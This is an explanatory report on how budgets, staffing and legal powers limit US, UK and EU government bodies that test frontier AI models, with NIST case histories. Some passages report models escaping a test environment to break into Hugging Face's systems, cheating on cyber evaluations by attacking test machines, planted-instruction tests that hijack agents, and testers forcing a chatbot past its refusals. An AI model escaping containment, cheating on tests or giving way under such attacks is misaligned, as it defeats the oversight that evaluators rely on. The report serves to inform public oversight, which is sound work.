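# How unfunded mandates and staffing limits shape government capacity to evaluate AI

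## The public bodies that test AI models, their duties and their means

Since 2023 several governments have set up small public bodies to test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The three most important are a center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory; the UK's AI Security Institute; and the AI safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office. Governments want these bodies to find out, preferably before a new model's release, whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon, and whether it stays under its operators' control.

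Testing AI models takes specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, a great deal of computing power, and access to models that private firms own. Governments have assigned this duty more readily than they have provided the means to carry it out. A duty assigned without the money to fulfill it is an unfunded mandate. American lawyers usually use the term for duties that Congress places on the states, but a legislature or a president can also impose an unfunded mandate on an agency, which is how the problem arises with AI.

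### Models, evaluations and the case for public testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In mid-2026 the term included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but newer models from the same companies have since overtaken them.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute presents its research as a list of questions. One is how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks, which a tester might measure by giving the model a practice network to attack and recording how far it gets. Another is how well current safeguards prevent misuse. To test this, the tester acts as a criminal would and tries to get the model to comply with requests it normally refuses. The institute also studies whether systems reliably behave as their makers intend,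 and whether they could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

Pre-release testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer offers the model to the public. Ability and safeguards need separate tests, because a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. Developers therefore often give the US center versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nobody can test ability this way on the public product.

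A company deciding whether to release or delay a model has a financial stake in its test results, which gives a government reason to check them. That stake is not evidence that the tests are bad, and the developer knows the model better than any outside tester, so it is not obvious that a government needs its own results. Chris Fall, then director of the US center, gave the official answer in the May announcement: "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI."

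Secrecy is probably a better argument, because judging whether a model gives real help to a weapons builder can take knowledge that governments keep classified. The center's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies taking part. It also matters who hears about trouble, and when. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, as complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

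There is also some evidence that public testers find vulnerabilities. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 Transformer article, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by the US center. Having a public tester therefore does not guarantee this benefit. Findings also change little unless someone with authority uses them. The US center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced the model offline in June 2026, but Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on what happened.

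### Three bodies and how they got here

The Biden administration created the US center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*).

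The center's work has changed less than its name. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also tests foreign models and, in theory, coordinates other federal agencies on AI risks. No statute gives it any of these duties. It acts because the commerce secretary designated it as the industry's main point of contact in government, and a later secretary could choose another body.

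The US AI testing center has had unsteady leadership. The White House removed one director four days into the job in April 2026. The replacement, Fall, left in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the head of NIST was also acting director of the center, which had a budget of $10 million a year (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). The administration was by then also drawing the center closer to the White House. In October, Reuters reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials there (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

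The UK institute also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. The science secretary renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, arguing in a statement on the UK Parliament website that the new name better fitted the team's work, which had always been on serious risks with security implications and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. The institute then moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, under the plan in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

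Being nearer the prime minister may help. But reorganisations take time, and this one split AI policy among several departments. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) quoted a consultant who expected to get no work done with the government before September or October, and who worried that nobody would be able to grasp AI policy as a whole. The institute's testing appears to have continued. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Under plans in the same press release, the institute has the extra work of helping the National Cyber Security Centre plan how Britain should respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents.

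Ministers treat the institute as a source of evidence, not a regulator. In a written answer to a fellow MP in April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said its role is to build an evidence base on AI risks and inform government decisions. The government believes the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. The institute therefore sees a model before release only if the company agrees, as companies often have. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

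The institute's funding has been steadier than that of its US counterpart. DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the finance ministry, HM Treasury, added £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The EU began with a law, the AI Act, which places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission enforces those duties through its AI Office, which has six units, one of them for safety, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Companies' obligations for new models started in August 2025, but the office had no power to enforce them for the first year. During that year, the office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models,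 including Mythos.

That changed on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office may now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it may ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and refusing access to a model can itself lead to a fine. However, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, and the office has said it prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

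The AI Office has few staff to use these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

### Powers, money and staff compared

| | US center | UK institute | EU safety unit |
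|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Designation by the commerce secretary, no statute: NIST, May 2026; Transformer, mid-2026 | Ministerial decision; in the Cabinet Office since July 2026: Cabinet Office | The AI Act: European Commission, 2026 |
| Power to demand access | None; voluntary agreements: Transformer, mid-2026 | None; companies' consent: Transformer, mid-2026 | Yes, through the AI Office, since 2 August 2026: WSGR Data Advisor |
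| Annual budget | $10 million: ABC News, November 2026. About $15 million with a loan: Transformer, mid-2026 | £60 million from 2026/27: DSIT, October 2025. A further £120 million, period not stated: HM Treasury, October 2026 | No separate figure |
| Total staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's: Transformer, mid-2026 | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams: AI Security Institute, before July 2026 | Over 40: Pisonero Hernández, 2026. Or 36: The Next Web, July 2026 |
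| Technical staff | No separate figure | Over 100: AI Security Institute, before July 2026 | Most of the 40 or so: Pisonero Hernández, 2026 |
| Power to block a release or fine | None: Transformer, mid-2026 | None: Transformer, mid-2026 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in serious cases; fines: WSGR Data Advisor, August 2026 |

The two US budget figures are compatible. Congress provided $10 million in a spending law, and a federal loan of $10 million spread over two years adds $5 million a year.

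The comparison with Britain depends on which of these figures one uses. ABC News put the US budget at about one-eighth of the UK's, while Transformer put the UK's at almost six times the US's. Both ratios are probably right, but they use different budget figures. At the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026 (£120 million to $161 million), the lower UK figure of £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times the lower US figure of $10 million. The older UK figure of £66 million is about $89 million, just under six times the higher US figure of $15 million. The eightfold ratio is better for comparing money that the US center can expect to have again after the loan runs out. For what each body could spend in 2026, before the new British money, £60 million against $15 million gives a ratio of a little over five.

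The extra £120 million will widen the gap by an amount that depends on how fast the institute spends it. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would bring the budget to £100 million a year, about thirteen times the US appropriation. The institute needed some increase, because DSIT meant the flat £60 million a year to "maintain current operations", and a flat budget buys less each year as prices rise.

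Virkkunen's figure of over 40 staff for the EU safety unit is better than The Next Web's figure of 36, because hers comes from the responsible official in a formal reply to Parliament and the other was given without a source. The lower figure may be an older count or leave out some category of staff. The difference matters very little, since either figure gives the unit around ten people for each of the four systemic risks named in the Commission's guidance (AI-enabled biological attacks, loss of control of a model, AI-run cyber attacks and large-scale manipulation).

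The money and the legal powers are available to different bodies. The UK institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the EU unit has staff of any kind, but it cannot make a company do anything. The EU unit can use legal powers that neither of the others has. The US center is the weakest of the three on paper, even though most of the leading developers are American companies. However, Transformer reported a widely held view that its technical staff are among the strongest in Washington. None of the three runs a licensing system in which a model needs official approval before release.

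Other countries have built smaller versions. Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that May. In November 2024, South Korea opened an institute inside a state electronics laboratory, and Canada founded a new body, also abbreviated CAISI, with an initial budget of C$50 million over five years. France linked existing public bodies in 2025 instead of founding a new one. Most of these governments attached the work to an organisation that already had staff and premises, which is cheaper than starting afresh but makes it hard to count how many people test models.

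### Why older agencies are a useful comparison

The AI bodies are at most about three years old, too young to show what happens to an agency whose duties outgrow its budget, but some older US agencies have been in that position for decades. The closest case is NIST, which houses the US center. Congress and successive presidents have asked NIST for measurements and standards in one new technology after another, and it has very little power to compel anyone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to inspect far more food plants than its inspectors can easily visit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft whose makers know them better than its own engineers do, and it lets some of the makers' employees carry out checks on its behalf. All of these agencies make technical judgements about complicated or fast-changing industries, and their duties have tended to grow faster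 than their budgets.

AI testing differs most from car crash testing in its methods. ABC News contrasted AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which runs cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Engineers broadly agree on what a crash test measures and can repeat it on next year's cars, but AI evaluators often have to invent tests for abilities that no model had a year earlier.

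Legal powers differ too. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and the FDA can order unsafe food off the market. Only the EU has similar powers over AI models, so the records of the FAA and the FDA are mainly relevant to the EU, while NIST's record is a better guide to the US and the UK. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, but even the EU cannot recall every copy of an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot presented its Kimi K3 model as the world's largest open-weight system.

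An aircraft design also stays in service for decades, whereas Mythos, Fable, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 all needed attention within a few months in 2026.

Most of these differences make the AI bodies' task harder. If an older agency fell behind despite settled tests and strong powers, an AI body with the same shortage of staff is unlikely to do better. The task is easier in one respect, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, compared with many thousands of food plants, and evaluators do not have to visit each company. The older agencies' successes are harder to apply to AI bodies than their failures. An aircraft maker accepts FAA inspectors because it cannot sell the aircraft without a certificate, whereas a company that lends a model to the US center or the UK institute can stop lending it.

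## How an agency gets a duty without the money: the record of NIST

In the US government, assigning work to an agency and paying for it are separate decisions, often made by different people in different years. Congress can order an agency to do work by statute. The president can bind agencies by executive order but cannot fund them that way, because the Constitution lets only Congress release money from the Treasury. The White House can also publish an action plan, which recommends work without legally requiring it.

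### The steps between a duty and a budget

Many statutes include an authorization, which creates a programme and may cap its funding but provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that Congress normally passes every year. Different committees write the two. Congress can authorize $20 million a year for a programme and then appropriate nothing.

An agency requests money long before Congress appropriates it. The June 2026 *NIST Budget Update*, by Gates and Szakal, NIST's budget and policy directors, describes the process. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the White House budget office. The president then sends a budget to Congress, where the House and Senate write separate bills and reconcile them. In June 2026, Congress had not settled funding for fiscal 2027, and the administration was already starting on the budget for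 fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. If an agency gets a new duty just after submitting its request, it may wait more than a year for money dedicated to that duty.

Congress often passes the appropriation late. Fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, but President Trump did not sign the law that funded NIST for that year until January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Until Congress passes the full-year appropriation, agencies usually depend on a stopgap law that holds them to roughly the previous year's spending and bars them from starting new programmes.

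The wording of Congress's funding instructions also matters. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes the statement that Congress published with the 2026 law, which calls for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work but "up to" $10 million of that for the US center. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give the center less and still follow the instruction.

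An agency that has a duty but no appropriation for it can seek a transfer from another agency, borrow from a government fund, or take money from its other programmes, and NIST has tried all three.

### Voting machines, 2002 to 2007

Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in October 2002, after the disputed 2000 presidential election exposed serious faults in voting machines. The act gave NIST three jobs, which the agency later described to Congress in *National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Role in Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*. NIST had to report on how to make voting machines easier to use, and to chair and support a committee that would draft new voluntary guidelines for them. It also had to evaluate the private laboratories that test the machines and recommend which ones the new Election Assistance Commission should accredit.

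NIST finished the usability report in January 2004. In February its acting chief of staff, Mat Heyman, said the agency had ended all its work under the act for lack of funding. Congress had cut NIST's budget by $22 million for that year, according to Government Executive's *Budget cuts curtail NIST cybersecurity work, other programs*. Heyman said NIST would also "substantially" reduce its cybersecurity work, which included protecting the systems that control power plants and water supplies. It is not surprising that NIST dropped the election work entirely, since it was a new duty without its own money and ending it meant closing the fewest established programmes.

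The same act gave the states $2.3 billion in fiscal 2004 to buy new voting machines. Congress gave NIST nothing that year for its work under the act, according to a briefing paper for a June 2004 hearing, printed in the House Committee on Science's *Testing and Certification for Voting Equipment* (2004). At the committee's urging, the administration found $350,000 for the most urgent work, about $1 for every $6,600 the states received for machines.

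Proper funding came through another agency, more than two years after Congress had authorized the work. Congress' *FY 2005 Consolidated Appropriations bill* gave the Election Assistance Commission $14 million and required it to transfer $2.8 million of that to NIST for activities "authorized under the Help America Vote Act of 2002". NIST's share now depended on the budget of a small commission that had to fight for its own funding.

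Meanwhile, states were buying machines that laboratories had tested under the old system. The committee's staff listed that system's faults: some of the standards, including those for security, were too general to test against, two laboratories might check the same feature in different ways, and manufacturers paid for the tests. When Georgia ran its own checks on new machines, it sent 5% of them back for defects. Some large states held off buying, partly because they did not know what the new standards would require.

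Once NIST had money, it worked quickly. The act allowed nine months from the appointment of the full drafting committee to write the first guidelines, and NIST and the committee delivered them on time in May 2005. The Election Assistance Commission then held a 90-day public review and received thousands of comments. States had to meet the act's requirements for voting systems by January 1, 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA)* (2026), so a state that waited for the final guidelines had very little time to buy equipment. The act required machines to meet an error rate from a 1990 standard.

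NIST took longer with the laboratories, recommending the first two in January 2007, a year after the states' deadline and after another national election. It was still evaluating five more, and it planned to spend 2007 and 2008 writing a common set of tests so that all laboratories would check machines the same way.

Lack of money was only one of the causes. The commission had no members until the end of 2003, and the drafting committee's nine months seem to have started only around August 2004. Even with full funding from the start of 2004, NIST could hardly have finished guidelines before the autumn, too late for that year's purchases. Judging from the dates, I think the funding gap delayed the guidelines by some months. It probably delayed the laboratory evaluations longer, since NIST had not begun them by June 2004. The act also let states and manufacturers ignore the standards, so earlier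 guidelines would not have guaranteed better machines.

The money for buying the technology arrived well before the money for checking it, and NIST could not make up the lost time after Congress funded the checking. AI evaluators have the same problem when they don't have a test ready before a developer releases a model.

### A database that outgrew its staff

An agency can also end up with an unfunded mandate when an existing duty grows. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws. Other organisations number and describe each flaw. NIST's analysts then add its severity and the products it affects, and security teams use that information to decide what to repair first.

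In February 2024 NIST sharply slowed this analysis, and thousands of new flaws piled up unanalyzed. The agency attributed the backlog to the growing number of flaws and to a change in support from other agencies. Its own budget was also cut that fiscal year, by nearly 12% according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. NIST brought in a contractor but missed its target of clearing the backlog by the end of September 2024. By March 2025 it was processing flaws at about its old speed but still falling behind, because submissions had risen by 32% in 2024. The next month it stopped routine work on entries from before 2018.

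The contractor helped, but the backlog still grew. A one-time payment can replace lost capacity, but it does not add capacity each year as the work increases. NIST does not control how many flaws people find or how many frontier models companies release.

NIST's laboratories have had no general funding increase to absorb such growth. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* of March 2026 shows laboratory funding of $857.2 million in both fiscal 2024 and 2025 and $843.9 million in 2026, a cut of less than 2% in dollars but more after inflation. NIST protected its priorities, including AI and cybersecurity, and spread the 2026 cut over everything else.

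The number of posts fell too. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 2,675 posts in the agency's main research account in 2025 and 2,450 in 2026, a fall of 8%. Many of the lost posts were probably vacant, because the full-time equivalent workforce was due to rise from 2,218 to 2,281 over the same period.

Building upkeep also competes for NIST's money. Congress raised the repair and maintenance budget from $87.8 million to $128 million for 2026, but the administration asked to cut it back to $87.8 million for 2027. Annual running costs would take $53.8 million of that, leaving $34 million for roofs, elevators, heating and emergency repairs.

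### AI duties and the money for them

NIST's AI duties have followed the same pattern, though the White House gave them more support than it gave the agency's election work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required NIST to write guidelines for safe AI development and for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Much of this was due within 270 days. Congress then allowed up to $10 million for the new AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024, while cutting NIST's total budget by nearly 12%. Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, asked for another $10 million but did not get it.

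President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration soon gave NIST a longer list of tasks. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends more than 90 actions, and NIST (2026) counts over 25 that name it. Some concern frontier models, such as building evaluations for national security risks and testing Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. Others have little to do with frontier models, such as helping write security standards for AI data centers, considering a benchmark for detecting deepfakes in court evidence, removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI risk framework, and measuring how much AI raises productivity in fields like healthcare and farming.

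The plan's legal status is weak. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that it is "a 'should' and not a 'shall.'" This may protect NIST somewhat, because an agency that runs short can drop a recommendation more easily than a legal duty. But it also weakens NIST's case for money, since Congress never voted for the tasks.

By July 2026 the White House was pursuing voluntary standards for frontier models, and Transformer reported that the center was likely to have a "crucial" part in them. The administration had sent Congress its 2027 budget that spring, before it could have known what the standards would require.

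The center's money has come from several places, and some of the larger figures in public debate are proposals:

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Provided: FedScoop |
| Technology Modernization Fund, 2024 | $10 million in total | Spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026: IFP |
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Provided: Federal Budget IQ |
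| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Before Congress: NIST |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Authorization only; a House committee approved it in June 2026: Transformer |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Authorization only; not yet introduced in mid-2026: Transformer |

Congress set the same maximum for the center in 2026 as in 2024, although its list of tasks had grown considerably. Additional money came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the fund, justified the award in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) by saying that agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them. That purpose is narrower than testing frontier models for national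 security, though the two overlap.

Stevens welcomed the money but called it a one-time grant, and said that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". IFP and Transformer call the money a loan. It is unclear exactly when the center received it. NIST's accounts show a $4.3 million transfer from the GSA for "IT modernization" in 2025, which is probably part of the award, and no such transfer for 2026. If the rest did not arrive in another form, the usual estimate of $15 million for the center's 2026 budget is somewhat too high.

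The increase requested for 2027 would more than replace the loan. NIST asked for $16 million on top of an existing $11 million, enough for 34 new posts. About $11 million of the increase would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million to research and published evaluations. (Gates and Szakal's June slides give a total of $28 million, apparently because they count an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work as part of the center's increase.) With the extra money, NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029, compared with four rising to five without it. The money would not guarantee those reports, because in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing any of its assessments, according to Transformer.

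This was the only programme increase in NIST's request. The administration wanted to cut the agency's other laboratory programmes by $145 million, including 35% of its biotechnology work and 32% of its quantum research. Some members of Congress asked for more. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) urged appropriators to raise NIST's AI funding above the 2026 level.

By early December 2026 the center had not received the increase. The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, excluding local projects, which is $119 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The $725 million is slightly less than the president requested, so a larger center would mean deep cuts elsewhere in NIST. The Senate committee published its draft on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal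 year, after what *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) called a long delay. The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as still unsettled.

The modernization fund's money for the center covered the period through September 2026, and the increase that should have followed had not arrived. This is consistent with the $10 million budget ABC News reported in November. On these figures, the center entered fiscal 2027 with about a third less money than the year before, although the White House had asked Congress to give it far more that year.

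### A bill with a ceiling of $20 million

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act could make the center's position more secure by writing it into law, and would authorize $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but almost nobody involved seemed to think the amount was right. Obernolte called it "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

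Transformer traced the figure to a House procedural rule that bars introduced bills from allocating an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center. Its anonymous sources said the rule stopped attempts to raise the amount before anyone formally offered them. Roll Call, however, reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million a year and then withdrew it. Roll Call's account is better evidence of what happened because it quotes members at a public meeting. The rule may well explain why he withdrew the amendment. Babin said he wanted to avoid anything that would "undermine future progress on the bill".

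Obernolte also admitted that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. IFP estimates that the full list of tasks would cost $84 million a year, about four times the bill's figure. The bill also authorizes less than the $27 million that the president requested for 2027. Congress sometimes appropriates more than it has authorized, so the center could still get the larger sum, but the bill would give opponents of the increase an argument.

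The bill's main benefit is probably permanence, which might make it easier to attract staff. The center would still need an appropriation every year, as NIST did after 2002.

At the same meeting the committee approved several other bills with work for NIST. Under these bills, the agency would write guidelines on using federal data to train AI, run a pilot programme on documenting AI models, support standards for tracing the origin of digital content, improve the measurement of data centers' energy and water use, and set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems. The flaw-tracking programme resembles the vulnerability database that NIST was already struggling to maintain. In the same month, the House spending bill proposed cuts to the laboratories that would do this work.

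### Could NIST simply move the money?

One reasonable objection is that NIST has money and the center is tiny by comparison. IFP argues that NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, that roughly 70% of it is flexible, and that leadership could move a meaningful share to the center without waiting for Congress.

In 2026 Congress put $1,249 million into the account, but $405 million of that was for projects that members of Congress had chosen, mostly outside NIST. The laboratories got the other $844 million. IFP's figure is close to the account's total for 2024, which also included $223 million for such projects. If 70% of the laboratories' money is flexible, managers have about $590 million to work with, rather than the $770 million that IFP's figures imply.

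But even the smaller sum is large compared with what the center needs. Raising the center's budget from $10 million to $27 million would take 2% of the laboratories' money, which looks possible for a determined director. Reaching IFP's $84 million would take almost 9% and would mean closing substantial programmes.

A percentage also overstates how easily NIST can redirect its flexible money, because much of that money pays people. In NIST's programme for AI, quantum science and biotechnology, pay and benefits made up about 55% of spending in 2025. A director can stop buying equipment for a quantum laboratory fairly quickly, but cannot turn its physicists into specialists in cyber attacks. The research account also pays for central services and standards coordination, according to the House Science Committee Republicans (2026), and every laboratory needs some of those.

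The easiest place to find money would be NIST's other AI work, which has about $45 million a year and overlaps with the center's. But moving $17 million would take more than a third of that money, and the work it funds includes many of the action plan's other tasks. Congress also intended "up to" $10 million for the center, and an agency that spends well beyond such a figure risks angering the committees that decide its next budget.

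NIST's 2025 budget suggests that lack of money was not the only limit. The agency had $51 million for AI that year but committed only $38 million. It had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of 67 full-time staff, so vacancies probably account for part of the uncommitted money. NIST planned to commit $70 million in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, which suggests that it carried the uncommitted money forward. Moving money between accounts will not produce much more testing at an agency that cannot fill its posts.

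The reply therefore holds for a modest increase but not for the full list of tasks. NIST's managers could probably have brought the center's funding close to the president's $27 million if the White House and the appropriations committees had supported them. In 2004, they ended their work on the country's voting machines even though they had a legal duty to help fix them and the same general power to move money, within a smaller budget.

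## What it takes to evaluate a frontier model: people, time and computing

Whether $10 million a year is too little for the US center depends on how much work an evaluation takes. The center's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, when the center was still called CAISI, gives a full account of that work for an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on June 16.

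### Access and tests

The center needed no permission to test GLM-5.2, which it downloaded from Hugging Face and ran on cloud servers it controlled. A closed model stays on the developer's systems, so the center has to reach an agreement with the developer first. Under the usual terms, according to slides NIST presented in March 2026, the center gets access before and after release, and the developer waives its terms of service so that staff may try to break the safeguards.

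Even with an agreement, testers may depend on the developer for information. METR (2026), an independent nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 partly on its own results and partly on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. Technical arrangements can also limit testing. When the UK institute and the US center tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the company had published the weights, the hosting setup allowed them to run only a selection of their cyber tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

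Testers also need benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Public benchmarks are free, but a developer chooses which results to advertise and may have trained its model on the questions. In DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks it had committed to in advance, including two that were not public, and found that the model matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

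Private tests take work to build. In PortBench, one of the center's tests, a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and the new version is run against hidden checks. For a second test, the center built a replica of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, including emails and documents. The center then plants instructions in those files to see whether they can hijack an AI agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Experts also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human specialist.

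### Finding a model's full ability

A model's score depends partly on three choices the tester makes: the prompt, the software that lets the model use tools, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may process before the test stops. Elicitation is the search for the setup that brings out a model's full ability.

Small choices in how a test is run can change scores considerably. Without a prompt format that Z.ai supplied, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the center's mathematics tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing setup alone could shift coding scores by more than the gap between leading models. The center's score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, also rose from about 21% in the July 8 report to 24% in the Kimi K3 report two weeks later, and neither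 report explains the change.

The center controls the agent software and token budgets in its comparisons, which makes them fair to the models and lets computers do nearly all the work. But these comparisons can understate what a model would do for a skilled, well-funded attacker. To look for that upper limit, specialists have to study the model's failures, change its tools or prompts, and try again. The size of the budget also matters. In mid-2026 AISI, the UK institute, reported that raising the usual caps on computing changed the measured ability of agents and how fast the frontier seemed to move.

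### Running the tests and reading the results

To check its own measurements, the center first reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. Software then fed tasks to the models and recorded what they did. The center also ran American models for comparison, with the developer's outer safeguards off when measuring ability and on when measuring refusals.

The cost of computing depends on the model and the number of tests. Kimi K3 had ten attempts at The Last Ones, each limited to 100 million tokens, so the test could use up to a billion. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's list prices, a billion tokens would cost about $15 if all were stored input and about $3,500 if all were new output. Both sums are small compared with a specialist's salary, but the best American models cost more, and a full evaluation includes many tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported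 in July that soaring computing costs were squeezing evaluators.

Reading the transcripts, which record the model's messages and actions in each run, takes more human time. AISI's *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read it all. Nobody reads everything, so language models now label the transcripts and point reviewers to the interesting parts. According to *Transect*, the labels can be wrong, and reviewers have to check them against the original passages.

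Evaluators look partly for cheating, because a model that finds the answer by a forbidden route may appear more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed tried to cheat in some cyber tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked the computer running the test. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses a language model to flag suspicious runs, but its staff still review transcripts by hand before publishing any measure of ability.

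IFP notes that evaluators also have to check whether a model failed because the question was flawed. In one of the UK institute's cyber tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible, so the model's failure was not evidence of weak ability. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

Automated searches also depend on people choosing the right records to search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. This search missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff came across while collecting files for METR. Software then scanned 481 million transcripts and a Claude model reviewed 9.2 million of them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*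 (2026). The wider search found no other case as serious.

### Experts and reports

People remain important in testing safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the UK institute's experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This work has become slower as safeguards have improved. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

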